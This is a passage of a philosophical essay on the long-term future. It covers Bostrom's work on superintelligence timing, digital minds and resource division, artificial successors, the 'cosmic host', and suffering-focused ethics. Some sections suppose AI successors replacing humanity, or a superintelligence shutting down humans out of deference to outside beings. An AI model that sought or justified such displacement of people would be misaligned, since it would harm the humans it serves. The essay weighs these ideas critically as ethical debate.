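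These cases suggest that each copy is worth as much to the being who has it as the original, and that variety, if it matters, is an additional good that belongs to the civilisation as a whole. Someone who values variety in this way must decide how much happiness she would sacrifice for it. If she thinks variety is nearly all that matters, she must accept that creating an exact copy of a happy planet achieves almost nothing.

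### An economy with nobody in it

Hedonium has experience and nothing else. Bostrom has also described a civilisation with nearly everything except experience. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argues that competition could produce one without anybody wanting it. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Human minds can run as software, so a successful mind can copy itself quickly instead of spending decades raising children.
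2. Software minds can buy abilities from specialists. One firm might sell arithmetic and another might put its customers' thoughts into words.
3. Standard modules work together better than the idiosyncratic parts of a human brain, so minds that outsource more earn more and make more copies of themselves.
4. Minds that keep their own faculties because they enjoy using them are paying for a hobby, and their share of the economy shrinks.
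5. The most efficient systems that result may contain nothing organised enough like a human mind to be conscious.

Science and trade would continue, and the economy might grow faster than ever. Bostrom came back to this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called such a society "a Disneyland without children".

In a second scenario, minds remain conscious but no longer enjoy anything. People like jokes, music, dancing and conversation partly because these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Dancing or joking well, for example, may have shown others that a person was healthy and intelligent. Software minds might prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting others inspect them, and play would then use resources without helping them survive or reproduce. Even a small drain on resources can matter a great deal over time. If a population that plays grows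 by 4% a year and an equally large one that only works grows by 5%, the playful one will make up less than a ten-thousandth of the total after a thousand years.

Bostrom offers these as possibilities, and some steps in the argument are doubtful. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious. If any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious, outsourcing could not produce an unconscious economy. Joy may not be inefficient either, since a mind that loves its work may do it as well as one that feels nothing. The argument also depends on continued growth. Once every resource has an owner who can defend it, hard-working populations can't expand at the expense of playful ones, and the playful ones can spend their wealth as they like. The argument is strongest if competition for resources continues for a very long time, or if those who spend less on enjoyment can use their savings to take what others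 own.

If those conditions hold, Bostrom thinks the only remedy may be a global policy that changes which kinds of mind prosper. Governments could, for example, tax purely efficient systems and subsidise beings that spend some time on love, art and play. A single country couldn't do this for long, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it. The policy would also have to begin while beings who care about such things still had enough power to impose it. Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

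Such control has dangers of its own. The agency would have to decide which minds could multiply, detect anyone who cheated, and keep its power for as long as competition remained a threat. If it turned cruel or made a mistake, no rival could resist it or show a better way to live. It would also need some idea of what to protect. Committed hedonists running a singleton might subsidise hedonium, while objective-list theorists might ban it.

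A safer, narrower task for the agency would be to make sure that conscious beings kept enough resources to live on, and otherwise let them decide how to live. Hedonists and most objective-list theorists could agree to this, since both see little or no value in a world without consciousness. Some desire theorists might not, because if an unconscious system can want things, getting them could count as wellbeing. The agency would still need a reliable test for consciousness, because with a bad one it might protect a vast population of machines that felt nothing and let the conscious beings die out.

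## Whose good counts: existing people, digital minds and successors

An agency that protected every conscious being would still have to decide whose interests to put first when resources ran short. It might favor people alive today, digital minds not yet built, or beings that could one day replace humanity. A future that is excellent for one of these groups could be fatal to another.

### If only existing people count

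Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of people now alive matter. He offers this as one standpoint among several and leaves future generations for later work. From this standpoint, he compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

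In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. That startling threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

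People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer, though some of them would die in the meantime. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

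Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait as 9.4 years. By then the risk would be about 19%, and about 21% of the people alive at the start would have died. Someone alive today could expect about 910 more years of life, compared with 700 with an immediate launch. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 6%, but 39% of people would die before the launch, and remaining life expectancy would fall to about 810 years.

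Long waits make sense in this model only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research is fast, the technology is soon safe enough to launch, and if research achieves nothing, waiting just means more deaths. Bostrom concludes that several refinements to the model don't radically change the picture, but some of his results are less stable than that suggests. If the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people also discount future years by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch. If life after the launch is then assumed to be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

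Bostrom sums up his tentative recommendation as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, because they would learn most about its safety once they could study the system itself. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A badly designed pause could, for instance, push the work into secret military projects or become a permanent ban.

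In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and mostly measures people's wellbeing, though many of them care about other things. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, arguing that the old may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so these wishes roughly cancel out. But many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and nothing in the model offsets that wish.

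Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection is more serious because the model averages across lives. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk could stand for the fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. By that average, the launch would be good for existing people, but few of those it would kill would accept that description.

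The answer changes a lot once future people count. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept bigger risks. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, but that we care only about whether humanity survives, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. It is then best to wait about 38 years, when the risk from the launch would be below 1%. Bostrom himself argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that very long delays could be worthwhile on such a view.

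A commenter on the online version of the timing paper points out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality. We would not exist if they had lost. That is a good reason to doubt that the interests of whoever is alive at the time should settle the matter, although those interests surely count for something.

### Minds that could benefit more than humans

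The timing paper also sets aside digital minds, which Bostrom classes among the "arcane" considerations. He had already examined them with Carl Shulman in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed software could be conscious, and they define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's 1974 objection to utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Derek Parfit found it hard to picture one life millions of times better than the best human life, but he noted that a large enough population could produce the same result. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could come to have claims this strong, and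 think it likely that at least one would work.

Three of the nine apply on almost any theory of wellbeing:

- Reproduction: because software minds can copy themselves so quickly, they could soon vastly outnumber humans.
- Cost of living: a digital mind would need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy them 120 months of life in place of one.
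- Speed: on fast hardware, a mind might live through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year.

Engineers could remove the boredom and satiety that limit human enjoyment, so that a digital mind spent more of its time happy. They might also create pleasures stronger than any a human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. Designers of digital minds would have no reason to keep that imbalance.

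On the desire theory, designers could create minds whose wishes were trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also create minds with superhumanly strong desires, but this is harder to make sense of, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern method compares the strength of one person's desires with each other, not with someone else's. If an objective-list theory is right, digital minds could have deeper friendships, vast knowledge and a spotless moral record.

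The last route depends on the size of minds. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets larger, very many tiny minds would produce the most wellbeing from the same resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. It would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

Not all of these routes lead to Nozick's monster. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one being whose claims outweigh a human's with many beings whose claims do so together. A billion copies of an ordinary mind would be more like the population of a large country than a monster. The distinction matters to anyone who refuses to add up claims across individuals. They could deny that a billion small benefits justify letting one human die, but they would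 have weaker grounds for rejecting the claim of a single being who stood to lose far more than the human.

People who count only the good of existing beings see no duty to create digital minds, so they can leave those minds out of account while they remain hypothetical. Once somebody creates digital minds, however, they will be existing beings, and their good will count too. Nicholas Agar, whose objections to radical enhancement rest on species-relative values, concluded that humans have reason not to create such beings in the first place.

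### A share of one ten-thousandth

If super-beneficiaries did exist, a simple utilitarian would have to hand them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare that outcome with two others:

| Division | To humans | To super-beneficiaries | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Close to 0% of the best | 100% |
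| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | Close to 0% of the best |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

The utilitarian's figures assume that value is proportional to resources and that humans produce comparatively little value. The human figure of 90% depends on how rich the future will be. The sun emits roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so 0.01% of its output would still be about two billion times our current use.

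Whether that is 90% as good for humans as having everything depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Suppose each tenfold increase is worth as much to people as the one before. The sun's whole output is about thirteen such steps above our present supply, and the human share in C is about nine steps above it, so humans would get about 70% of the benefit. For them to get 90%, the total would have to be some forty steps above today's supply, or later steps would have to be worth less than earlier ones. The latter is plausible, because after the first few steps people would have nearly everything a human being can use.

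Even if the compromise, C, gives humans only 70% of what they want, it is attractive to both sides if neither knows who will win. Suppose humans and super-beneficiaries each have an even chance of ending up with everything. Humans and total utilitarians could then each expect 50% of what they want from the contest, while C would give humans 70% and total utilitarians 99.99%. A strict utilitarian who was sure of getting B, where super-beneficiaries get everything, would still refuse C. If the resources could support a billion billion wonderful lives, setting aside the human share would mean a hundred trillion fewer of them.

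Someone who believes in equality may object that C privileges humans, but whether it does depends on how many digital minds there are. If there were ten billion humans and a hundred trillion digital minds, 0.01% would give each human a roughly equal share. If there were ten thousand times as many digital minds as that, each human would have about ten thousand times the average. Equal shares could then kill humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a basic income divided equally among everyone. As digital minds multiplied, the payment would fall to what a digital mind needs to survive, which is far less than a human needs. If officials instead paid whoever would benefit most, they would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

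Limits on copying would ease the problem, and Shulman and Bostrom argue well that they needn't be discriminatory. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would presumably restrict how many they had, or make parents deposit enough money to support each child. Digital minds could live under the same rule. This argument justifies limiting future copies but not giving less to minds who already exist.

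Partiality toward humans is another defence of C. Governments spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and most people think this is permissible. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other races and abusing animals. They also point out that a digital colleague or assistant might be closer to us than a human stranger on another continent. These are strong objections to a policy like A, in which humans take everything because they are human. Justifying C requires much less partiality, since C only lets an older and needier population keep a ten-thousandth of the total.

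Keeping that share might be harder than justifying it, because humans couldn't defend it against a vastly larger and faster population. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. Many people would be uneasy if a parent genetically engineered a child to be obedient, and this proposal seems similar. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that they could add respect for humans in a way that causes no inner conflict. That is reassuring if the minds have splendid lives and only have to leave humans' small share alone, but it wouldn't justify designing servants who were content to be exploited, because their agreement would show only that the designers had succeeded.

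### Neither property nor an instant majority

People could make two opposite mistakes about digital minds long before anyone divides up a galaxy. One is to treat conscious minds as property. A company that owned such a mind could run a thousand copies of it, work them without rest, and delete them when a better model appeared. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequent replacement, so a mind capable of living for centuries might last only a few days. If dying young is a misfortune for someone who could have had a long life, the total loss would be enormous.

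The other mistake is to give digital minds the rights of human citizens without changing anything else. Suppose a country with 50 million voters gives the vote to one digital mind, and the mind and all its copies each make one new copy a day. After 26 days there would be 67 million of them. They could win any election and rewrite the property laws, including how much humans get to own. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies herself might have to divide her vote among the copies, and the same rule could apply to humans if they ever learned to copy themselves.

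People are more likely to drift into the first mistake, since owners would profit from it and the victims would have no say. The second might be harder to undo, because the new majority would have to vote itself out of power. Avoiding both requires separating protections that most countries now grant together. For example, a government could ban cruelty towards digital minds and restrict their deletion well before deciding how to count their votes. On his website, Bostrom describes a later paper with Shulman on these questions and writes that finding a "modus vivendi" with such minds is becoming urgent.

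### Whether successors could take our place

Some philosophers think that humanity should give up even the ten-thousandth. Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, both pioneers of AI, had suggested by the 1990s that artificial successors might desirably replace us. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), turned the idea into an argument:

1. If we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
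2. We will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, including traits that would give them better lives than ours.
3. Those beings could have a significantly better world if the planet's resources went to them instead of to future humans.
4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

Even if extinction came about because a generation had no children and nobody died early, many people would count childlessness, or the end of everything their ancestors built, as a very large loss. Shiller's conclusion also depends on scarcity. On one crowded planet, humans might use resources that could support many better lives. But a civilisation that could draw on whole galaxies could keep humans in comfort with a tiny share of its resources, so there would be little reason for them to disappear.

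In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue instead that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They base this value on our being sentient, conscious and rational. Successors could have all three qualities, so the argument gives a stronger reason not to treat humans as disposable than to insist that the future contain humans in particular. Lavazza and Vilaça do accept successors as a backup in case some other threat destroys us. The philosopher Alexandre Erler replies in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that this might make people too ready to accept extinction when they should concentrate on preventing it. He also asks what such a future would be worth if the successors weren't conscious.

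The online essay *Why I am not a successionist* makes a more personal objection. Its author wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise family members to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and feels the same about humanity. If human extinction were inevitable, the author would understand someone who took comfort in surviving machines, but not someone who chose extinction. Like the daughter who would not want a robot in her mother's place, people can love humanity without thinking it the best possible species. Such attachment gives humans a good reason to refuse to be replaced, though it wouldn't entitle them to take whatever they liked from other conscious beings.

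In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates views that extinction is bad only because of how it happens from views that it also involves a further loss. Someone who holds the first kind of view might see nothing wrong with a peaceful replacement in which nobody suffered or died early. On the second kind of view, whether the replacement would be bad depends on what would be lost. Worthy successors could supply abundant happiness and knowledge, but they could continue human families and traditions only if they had in some sense grown out of them.

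Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, so his definition allows for a good future without humans. Whether a particular replacement should count as a success depends on whether the successors are conscious, how good their lives are, and how they came to inherit the world. If they killed us to take the planet, they would have wronged us terribly, however well they lived afterwards.

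### Neighbours beyond Earth

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that beings from beyond Earth may also have a claim on what we do. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced alien civilisations, superintelligent machines, a god, or the operators of a computer simulation in which we live. Bostrom thinks there probably is one, partly because an infinite or extremely large universe would almost certainly contain civilisations far more advanced than ours.

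Such beings might share norms, as countries do. Bostrom gives several reasons why we might respect those norms. The host might affect our interests later, or might already be acting on its predictions of what we will do. It might also know more about morality than we do. Ordinary courtesy might be another reason. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger has some reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to close it. Bostrom concludes that we should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands. He thinks the host might want us to build one, since it could work out the norms and follow them better than we can.

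Unlike the passenger, who can hear what the others want, nobody knows what a cosmic host would want, whether its members agree, or whether distant civilisations have norms at all. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the idea relies on poorly grounded assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AI, including that different kinds of mind would come to think alike. It is much easier to believe that advanced beings exist somewhere in a vast universe than to believe any of these assumptions.

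Deference to the host could also be dangerous if taken literally. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it judged that the host would prefer it not to exist. By the same reasoning, it might shut us down too. A more limited modesty is easier to defend. Bostrom observes that humans would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred, so we would lose little by leaving room for others. If we asked digital minds to leave us 0.01%, we would be hoping for the same restraint from them.

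## Whether happiness can make up for suffering

A future with room for everyone could still contain someone whose life was torment. In *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), Ursula K. Le Guin imagined a city with one such person. The people of Omelas are intelligent, passionate and very happy, and they have no king, slaves or secret police. But a starved child of nearly ten sits in its own filth in a locked basement room, and the city's happiness depends on the child's misery. Nobody may even speak kindly to the child, and if anyone brought it out and comforted it, everything good in Omelas would be destroyed that day.

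Children in Omelas usually learn about the bargain between the ages of eight and twelve, and those who go to see the child are horrified. Most come to accept it, partly by telling themselves that the child is now too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few people walk out of the city alone and never return.

The idea predates Le Guin. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother whether he would agree to design a world that finally gave people happiness and peace if doing so required torturing one tiny creature to death. William James (1891) imagined millions of people kept permanently happy on the condition that one "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" live in lonely torture. He thought it would be hideous to enjoy happiness accepted on those terms. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) quotes both passages.

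Ivan's brother can refuse, and then nobody is tortured or made happy. But in Omelas the bargain already exists. The citizens can accept it, end it and destroy the happiness of thousands, or leave, which does nothing for the child. A reader can therefore sympathise with those who leave without believing it would be better if Omelas had never existed.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks readers sympathise because the citizens are wronging the child and nobody wants to be complicit. He changes the story so that the child lives in a far-off country and isn't the source of anyone's happiness, but the people of Omelas would have to destroy their happiness to rescue her. He no longer reacts the same way to this version. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), similarly argues that building a utopia on the forced suffering of innocent people would seem wrong even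 if it left less suffering overall than the alternative, so the reaction can't just be a wish to minimise suffering. Omelas seems to be better evidence about what we may do to people than about how to weigh happiness against suffering.

### Four positions on one future

Suppose a vast future contains a million trillion joyful lives and a trillion lives of agony, a ratio of a million to one. Count each joyful life as 1 and, before any extra weighting, each life of agony as minus 1. People could then take four positions:

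- Equal weights: happiness and suffering of the same size cancel out, as classical utilitarians believe. The future has 99.9999% of the value it would have without the agony.
- Extra weight: suffering counts for more by some factor. If the factor is ten, the future still has 99.999% of that value. It is better than extinction unless the factor is a million or more.
- The threshold view: some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. If the trillion lives are that bad, the future is worse than extinction, and adding more joyful lives wouldn't help.
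- Suffering only: happiness has no value except when it reduces suffering. The future is worse than extinction, and would be even if each of the trillion people suffered nothing worse than a pinprick.

Ord classes the last three views as forms of "negative utilitarianism" when combined with the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome. He also describes a stricter version of the threshold view, on which happiness can decide between outcomes with equal suffering, but no amount of it can outweigh even a pinprick.

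A future with a million happy people for every one who suffers could still contain a trillion people who suffer, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. In Vinding's larger example, 99.999999% of a population of 10^32 are extremely happy, but 10^24 people still live in extreme suffering, far more than the Earth could physically hold. He asks what could justify creating such a future.

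### The case for giving suffering priority

Vinding uses "suffering-focused ethics" for any view that gives special priority to reducing suffering. Many such views owe something to the philosopher Karl Popper, who also criticized utopian politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He also denied that pain and pleasure lie on a single scale, with pain as negative pleasure.

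Ord replies that Popper compares someone badly off with someone well off, so we may just be giving priority to the worse off. As a test, he suggests a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would help the wretched person, or even hesitate, cares about more than suffering.

One of Vinding's examples partly avoids this problem. Two children can ride a roller coaster together or not at all, and neither would mind missing it. One would love the ride and the other would find it very unpleasant. Vinding thinks they shouldn't ride, and that this is arguably still true if many more children would love it. The children start out equally well off, so giving priority to the worse off explains less of his judgement. But if the ride would delight a thousand children and make one feel queasy, many people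 would probably let them ride.

In one thought experiment, pressing a button makes one stranger torture another. In one case this gives a third person enormous pleasure, and in the other it saves the third person from even worse torture. Vinding thinks pressing the button could be permissible only in the second case, however great the pleasure in the first. This is a more persuasive test than Omelas because the victim suffers for someone else's good in both cases.

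Vinding also relies on the judgement of people who have suffered terribly. In 1973 a gas explosion killed Dax Cowart's father and severely burned two-thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated him for fourteen months, although he repeatedly asked them to let him die. He later earned a law degree, married and described himself as happy. He still wished he had been killed rather than treated, and thought no happiness could compensate for what he had been through. Vinding's principle is that we should give the highest priority to preventing suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable and believes no good could outweigh, even if she believes it only briefly.

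Cowart had experienced both extreme pain and a good life afterwards, which makes him a better judge than most. But other survivors might disagree with him, and someone in ecstasy might briefly think it worth any amount of pain. Vinding doubts that anyone would stand by that judgement later, and says that when such judgements conflict we should side with whoever is worst off. Siding with the worst off is a moral choice that testimony can't settle. It is more attractive when the happiness goes to people other than those who suffer, as it would in the future with a trillion lives of agony. Derek Parfit held that benefits to someone who is already well off can't compensate another person for her burdens, though Vinding notes that Parfit also thought good lives could sometimes make up for bad ones.

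In a Future of Life Institute survey of more than 14,000 people, "minimizing suffering" was the most popular goal for a future civilisation. But someone can put suffering first and still think that enough happiness could outweigh it.

Mogensen derives the threshold view from premises that don't mention it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. However many happy lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are barely not worth living along with them would make things worse overall.
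2. Some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living.
3. If so, even one life of agony is worse than any number of barely bad lives. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten trillion of them, which contradicts the second premise.
4. So no number of happy lives can make up for adding even one life of agony.

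The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Without the first assumption, Mogensen can still show that some number of lives of agony, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of happy ones.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Someone who accepts the total view of populations has to reject the second premise and say that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, which many people find repugnant. One can also reject the first premise by holding that some lives are so rich in things like autonomy or meaning that they would be worth adding alongside any number of barely bad ones. Both answers are hard to accept, but so is regretting a galaxy of wonderful lives because of a single terrible one.

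### What the stricter views imply

Ord objects to counting only suffering by describing a world full of love and excitement, with no suffering at all. Its people are about to lose nearly everything they enjoy. Their only remaining pleasures will be muzak and potatoes, though they still won't suffer. If only suffering counts, you have no reason to prevent this loss, even if you could. It is hard to see how anyone who cared about these people could accept that.

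The threshold view avoids this result because happiness counts unless some suffering is bad enough to override it. Ord objects that the view requires a strange jump in value. Pains could be arranged in a long series from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no pain is infinitely worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. If there were a hundred steps, each making the pain at most ten times worse, agony would be at most 10^100 times as bad. So if some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness could outweigh agony.

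A defender could put the jump at the point where pain becomes unbearable, which Vinding describes as the point where the sufferer can't consent to it however hard she tries. That is less arbitrary than choosing a number on a scale. But two people might feel almost the same pain, and on this view happiness could make up for one person's pain but not the other's. Ord concedes that someone could accept a result like this if they really had to.

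Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without enough caveats or references to published replies. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique* (2022) also accuses Ord of misrepresenting Popper. According to Ord, Popper meant reducing suffering to be one of three rules of thumb for public policy, not a complete theory of right and wrong.

### The charge of favouring extinction

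In 1958 R. N. Smart argued that someone who wanted only to minimise suffering should destroy the world, even violently, because this would cause far less suffering than it would prevent.

Many suffering-focused philosophers reply that suffering isn't the only thing that matters. Jamie Mayerfeld thinks no amount of bliss could justify allowing one being's lifelong torture, but he also values autonomy and persons for their own sake, and Vinding quotes him as "sure that it is wrong to seek the destruction of sentient life". Mogensen adds that the threshold view ranks outcomes and doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do.

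Vinding also argues that even people who want only to minimise suffering have practical reasons not to try to destroy humanity. An attempt would probably fail, and it would make people less cooperative and less concerned about suffering. If it succeeded, another civilisation might settle our part of the universe and cause more suffering than we would have. He admits considerable uncertainty about this.

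These replies give defenders good reasons not to kill anyone, but they are less helpful if an asteroid is about to end all life painlessly, because a rule against killing doesn't require anyone to deflect it. Mayerfeld could justify deflecting it by appealing to the value of the people who would die, but a strict suffering-minimiser would have to argue that the survivors were likely to prevent more suffering than they caused.

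It might help to set the threshold so low that nobody will ever live a life that bad. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people. The expected number of such lives would then be below one only if each person's chance of living one were less than one in 10^28.

Defenders also point out that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. It implies that we should kill everyone if happier beings would take our place, as the hedonist's case for hedonium suggested. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. So the charge is a poor reason to prefer the classical theory, though it may be a reason to reject both.

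### How much extra weight?

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that someone unsure which moral view is right should give bads such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. With weights in that range, a future with a million joyful lives for each life of agony would still be superb. A future with only eight joyful lives for each life of agony would be better than extinction if bads counted four times as much as goods, but worse if they counted ten times as much.

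Any such estimate depends on how much weight the threshold view gets. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that the worst suffering mattered infinitely more than happiness, averaging across views by their probability would also give an infinite factor. To reach a modest factor, they would have to limit the influence of extreme views or rule them out.

Ord doubts that such a factor makes sense, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If the units are defined so that one of each matters equally morally, the factor is one by definition. If they are defined so that one of each affects a person's wellbeing equally, giving suffering extra weight can make everyone worse off. Suppose each person would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. With a factor of more than two, it would be wrong to let them. One way to avoid this is to let people make such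 trades within their own lives and apply the extra weight only when one person suffers for another's happiness. Vinding notes that many views make this distinction, although his own principle about unbearable suffering applies in both cases.

In a video on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benthamite suggests defining a unit of happiness as the happiest brain that someone could make from a given number of particles, and a unit of suffering as the most miserable brain that they could make from the same number.

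Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) compares hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, with dolorium, its equivalent for pain. By default, Shulman expects the two to be equally efficient, even if evolution has left animals' pains and pleasures unbalanced. If he is right, a hedonist who weighs pain and pleasure equally can be optimistic about any civilisation that makes moderately more hedonium than dolorium, which might take only weak benevolence.

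One commenter objected that pain might be easier to produce because an organism can be damaged in far more ways than it can be healthy. Shulman replied that damage hurts because evolution linked it to pain, and that artificial minds needn't work that way. Knutsson (2017) thinks that asking whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient may be meaningless until someone explains what a unit of either is, and compares it to asking the same about fear and pride. He adds that dolorium might take fewer resources to build than hedonium even if both used energy equally efficiently.

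Benthamite's definition wouldn't settle whether pleasure and pain take equal energy to produce, because it stipulates that they do. If the most miserable brain were much worse than the happiest one was good, we would have to express the difference as a moral weight. Shulman's assumption that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how to make either, but it is a guess. If dolorium were a thousand times as efficient, a civilisation that devoted a million times as much energy to hedonium would produce only a thousand times as much pleasure as pain. If suffering also counted ten times as much as an equal amount of pleasure, the good would outweigh the bad by a hundred to one.

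### Futures worse than nothing

Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at zero on their scale, so a future with enough suffering in it has negative value. MacAskill classes risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, commonly called "s-risks", under Flourishing rather than Surviving, so in his scheme humanity could survive and still end up with a future worse than extinction.

Such a future could come about without anyone wanting it. For example, owners might mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds. Vinding cites an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and by Torres that settling space would lead to continual war. People might also take wild animals to other planets. A cod can produce a million or more young, nearly all of which soon die, and Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that most sentient animals have lives not worth living, though these lives may fall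 only slightly short. Whether enough of them could outweigh the best human lives depends on the first premise of his argument.

A commenter on Shulman's post suggested that if powerful groups wanted to create hedonium, their rivals might threaten to create dolorium unless those groups handed over resources. The futures with the most pleasure might then also be the most likely to contain extreme pain. Shulman replied by asking whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

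These possibilities affect whether it is good to raise the odds of survival, because the benefit is the increase in probability multiplied by the average value of the futures that follow. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of one that contains only suffering and is worth minus 0.5. The average is 0.04, so survival is worth promoting. But if suffering deserves four times as much weight, the bad future is worth minus 2 and the average falls to minus 0.11. Making survival more likely would then make things worse in expectation. If people could cut the chance of the bad future to 1%, the average would rise to about 0.08, and survival would be worth promoting again.

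MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. Someone who holds the threshold view couldn't accept that reasoning, because she thinks no number of good futures could make up for a serious chance of unbearable suffering. Vinding advises people with such views to work on making the worst futures less likely instead of trying to stop humanity from settling space, because almost everyone else wants to avoid the worst futures too.

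## Survival against quality: which matters more to improve

If the futures in which humanity survives are good on average, making survival more likely is worthwhile, but improving those futures might be worth even more. Bostrom's work has encouraged many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, to concentrate on survival. MacAskill has argued since 2025 that improving the quality of the future is comparably important.

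### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates what humanity loses by not having settled space yet. Stars give off energy that now goes unused, but an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time. If people live for about a century, each century of delay means 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for each second.

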